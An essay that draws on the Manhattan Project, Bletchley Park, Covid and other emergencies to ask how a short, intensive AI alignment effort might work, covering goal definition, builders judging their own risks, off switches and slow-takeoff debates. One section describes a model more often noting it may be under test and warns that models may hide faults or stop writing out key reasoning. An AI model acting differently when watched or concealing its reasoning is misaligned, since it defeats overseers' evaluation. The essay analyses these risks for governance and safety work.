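In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people solve the problem if they build superintelligent agents that don't go rogue and if they can still get the main benefits from those agents. The agents don't have to be safe forever or at every level of ability. He distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it by not building such agents, and from handling it in a way that gives up much of the benefit. In earlier notes with the same title, he calls his definition "somewhat deviant" because it does not assume that the AI shares human values. Someone who thinks shared values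 are the whole point could therefore consider a project a failure even if it met Carlsmith's definition.

If a company moved 50,000 AI researchers to safety work during a short window, someone would have to tell them what to aim for. Disagreement about that would use up scarce time that Los Alamos was able to spend on lenses and detonators.

But the bomb's goal was clear partly because it left out the hardest part, managing the weapon afterward. Martin and Halina observe that the Manhattan Project was plainly a success only if the aim was to produce a gadget. Physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which foresaw an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government did not follow their advice. If "success" had included managing the weapon, Groves would have had as much trouble defining it as alignment researchers do. People can also agree on a useful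 part of a goal without agreeing on the whole, such as supervising a model that is better than its supervisor at a particular task. But a company could finish the parts it can define and announce that it has finished the whole job.

### When the thing under study changes

An AI system changes with each round of training, whereas the plutonium-240 that surprised Los Alamos in 1944 kept the same properties while scientists worked around it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its model Sonnet 4.5, whose mentions that it might be in a test rose from 20% of the time at one point in training to 80% later. A safety method that worked on the early version could fail on the released one, and trying to fix a fault might teach the system to hide it.

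An AI system may have been trained on published descriptions of the tests it will face, so its behavior could depend on what researchers know. The problems in other emergencies also changed, but not usually for that reason. Sand was wearing away the blowout preventer at Macondo while engineers tried to close it, and HIV mutates, but neither was responding to what the researchers knew. Codebreaking comes closer, because German officers would have replaced their ciphers if they had discovered that Bletchley was reading them. Even so, the Germans made most of their changes without knowing what the British could do.

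AI developers have some advantages over the Bletchley codebreakers, who could not experiment on the German operators. Developers can copy the system, ask it the same question in a thousand different ways, record what happens inside it and go back to last month's version. These advantages are large as long as the system stays on the company's computers and people can still understand what they find.

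One practical lesson from the codebreakers still applies to AI. Turing designed his method to keep working if the Germans changed their procedure. A developer who relies on reading a model's written reasoning needs the same caution, because later models may stop writing down the parts that matter.

### The builders as safety inspectors

Pfizer and Moderna raced to make a vaccine, but the FDA decided whether to authorize it. AI companies race to build the systems, do most of the research on making them safe, and also decide when they are safe enough. Tooze thinks money separates the present from the time when the atomic bomb was built, and describes today's technology as fueled by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

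Although the finance is new, builders have judged their own risks before. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and wondered whether it could set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". After more calculations, the physicists, including Teller, convinced themselves that it couldn't happen.

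They were right, but Ord points out that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and that the scientists had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe to build. He compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because its scientists had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the isotope they were counting on. They had worked on that calculation for much longer than on the 1942 one. One later mistake doesn't tell us how reliable the earlier work was, but it makes it hard to say that the chance of a serious error was below 1%. Ord thinks people should have demanded at least that level of safety.

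He suggests that the project could have kept its secrecy and still asked a "red team" to make the best possible case against going ahead, and had a separate group of physicists analyze the danger without seeing the first group's reasons. Both steps would be cheap for an AI company, and the evaluators who moved into Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn could do some of this work.

Advisers can also be less independent than they look. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses Benjamin Wilson's history of Cold War experts who advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked privately for weapons makers. People who are neither greedy nor foolish may keep building something they fear. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons and found them "eerily similar" to those AI developers give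 now.

So this difference is mostly one of degree, and history is useful as a warning. BP had to stop its own leak while facing a fine for every barrel spilled, and the work went better once outsiders could question its plans.

### Making the window longer

Scientists responding to a virus or a war cannot move their deadline, but much of the AI deadline comes from the AI companies themselves. If the companies can slow down, planners may be wrong to treat 12 months as fixed when they ask how much safety work fits into that time.

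Barnett and Scher (2025) take this view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop frontier AI development everywhere, and think the world should eventually use it. They think it might then take decades of research before anyone could safely resume. If they are right, no realistic speed-up would make the 12-month plan work. With the twofold speed-up METR estimates, 20 years of ordinary research would still take ten.

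Governments can interrupt the use of finished AI models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. Stopping research inside several companies and two rival countries is much harder.

Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) explains part of the difficulty with the 1963 test-ban talks. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

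Daley imagines the US and China agreeing to declare their largest training runs to each other. This would give warning without limiting either country. It could work if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that did expect this would have little reason to let the other watch, and no monitoring technology would change its mind. Daley calls his use of the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic": people can learn from arms control how to think about inspection and doubt, but they can't infer from it that Washington and Beijing share an interest in restraint.

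Slowing AI development would also cost more than slowing the Manhattan Project would have in 1942. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, which is consistent with much of the money at stake being American.

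People could sometimes change the length of past windows too. Kennedy gained time by choosing a quarantine, while Sencer left others with less time by attaching a two-week deadline to the whole swine flu program. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before using it, to avoid an arms race. Ord recounts that Roosevelt was persuaded but Churchill refused. Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked, but Soviet spies already had access to many of the secrets, so trying it would have risked little. The possibility of slowing down therefore makes AI different from an epidemic, but perhaps not so different from the bomb.

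### Covid-19 and a slow AI takeoff

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued about what the pandemic implied for a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years and people see it coming. One common definition of a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

One side thought Covid was a discouraging precedent. Governments had experience with SARS, a related virus, and Western countries had at least a month's warning while Covid spread in China. Most did not use the time to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, and some people were still comparing the virus to flu in March. A slow takeoff would give similar warnings, and the same institutions might again fail to act on them.

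A critic replied that the pandemic had produced new practical problems, such as every country needing masks at once, whereas the underlying causes of misalignment probably wouldn't change much as AI improved. The critic also argued that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but fast enough for a transition lasting years. Finally, developers could keep a misaligned system from being deployed, while health officials could only limit the damage from a virus that already existed. Others objected that governments had failed at familiar tasks, such as approving tests. The critic accepted that this weakened the first argument but kept the other two.

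A third participant thought the virus was a better model of a *fast* takeoff because it seemed to come without warning, whereas a gradual spread of AI would be as obvious as the spread of cars. The reply was that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all been warnings, and that even if every home had a robot, some people would dismiss the risk because their own robot had shown no sign of trying to take over the world.

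People who agreed on most of the facts about Covid drew opposite lessons from it, depending on which features they thought AI would share. The critic's strongest argument depended on having several years. Two months of hesitation would take up a sixth of a 12-month window, and if much of the evidence arrives only after the window opens, the pessimists' reading of Covid fits better. A later, more hopeful observation from the same discussion was that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions may improve with practice, at least when the next problem resembles the last one.

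### Which lessons survive

Ord lists several differences between the development of AI and that of the atomic bomb, including the absence of a world war and the larger role of companies. He suggests reading the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. It can give people hints about dangers and strategies they had not considered.

This is a reasonable defense of learning from one case. A single example can show that something is possible, such as an expert committee overlooking fast neutrons for two years, but not how often it happens. But people can choose the hints they like, as Hammond and van Merwijk did when they drew opposite conclusions from the same project.

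Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison more broadly after reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She accepts that AI is mostly software, has many civilian uses, moves faster and belongs largely to private companies. But she finds that writers often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, and use old proposals for international control to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in an American lead. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason, even though chips are very different from uranium. Sometimes the comparison is useful because it shows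 that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Her defense works better for designing policy than for forecasting. Someone who wants to know how much alignment research fits into a year does need the earlier projects to resemble it, and they mostly don't. The lessons of the past cases can be sorted in the same way:

| Lesson | What it relies on | Does that hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash program can deliver in one to three years | A clear goal and a recognizable success | Only for parts of the problem |
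| Try several approaches and keep the one that works | A test that can tell them apart | Only where the tests can be trusted |
| Build before testing is finished | An unproven product is harmless in storage | Not if the system is dangerous inside the company |
| Let outsiders question the builders | Builders have reasons to be optimistic | Yes |
| Decide in advance what evidence would change the plan | People under pressure keep to the old plan | Yes |
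| Write protocols and contracts early | Approvals and negotiations take time | Yes |

The lower three lessons are about people and organizations, so they would hold even if alignment were unlike any earlier technical problem. They are also less exciting than the upper three, which may be why people who call for a new Manhattan Project seldom mention them.

Critics of the nuclear analogy also accept the need to prepare in advance. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon advise people who work on verifying AI agreements to prepare the technical side now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They think politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and expect the same with AI. Barnett and Scher, who would rather not have a crash program, still want emergency response plans and a list of research to hand to AI systems once the systems can do it.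 Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the history of spying. Because key ideas leak, a company that leaves safety until just before it reaches general intelligence may have almost no lead left in which to work on it.

Early plans may address the wrong problem. The licensed Ebola vaccine was made for a different virus from the one that broke out in the Congo this year, but researchers could still reuse the ring trial and test that vaccine first. A plan for an AI emergency could be wrong about the kind of system involved and still save weeks, if it settled who could see the model, who could order a halt and whom they had to call.
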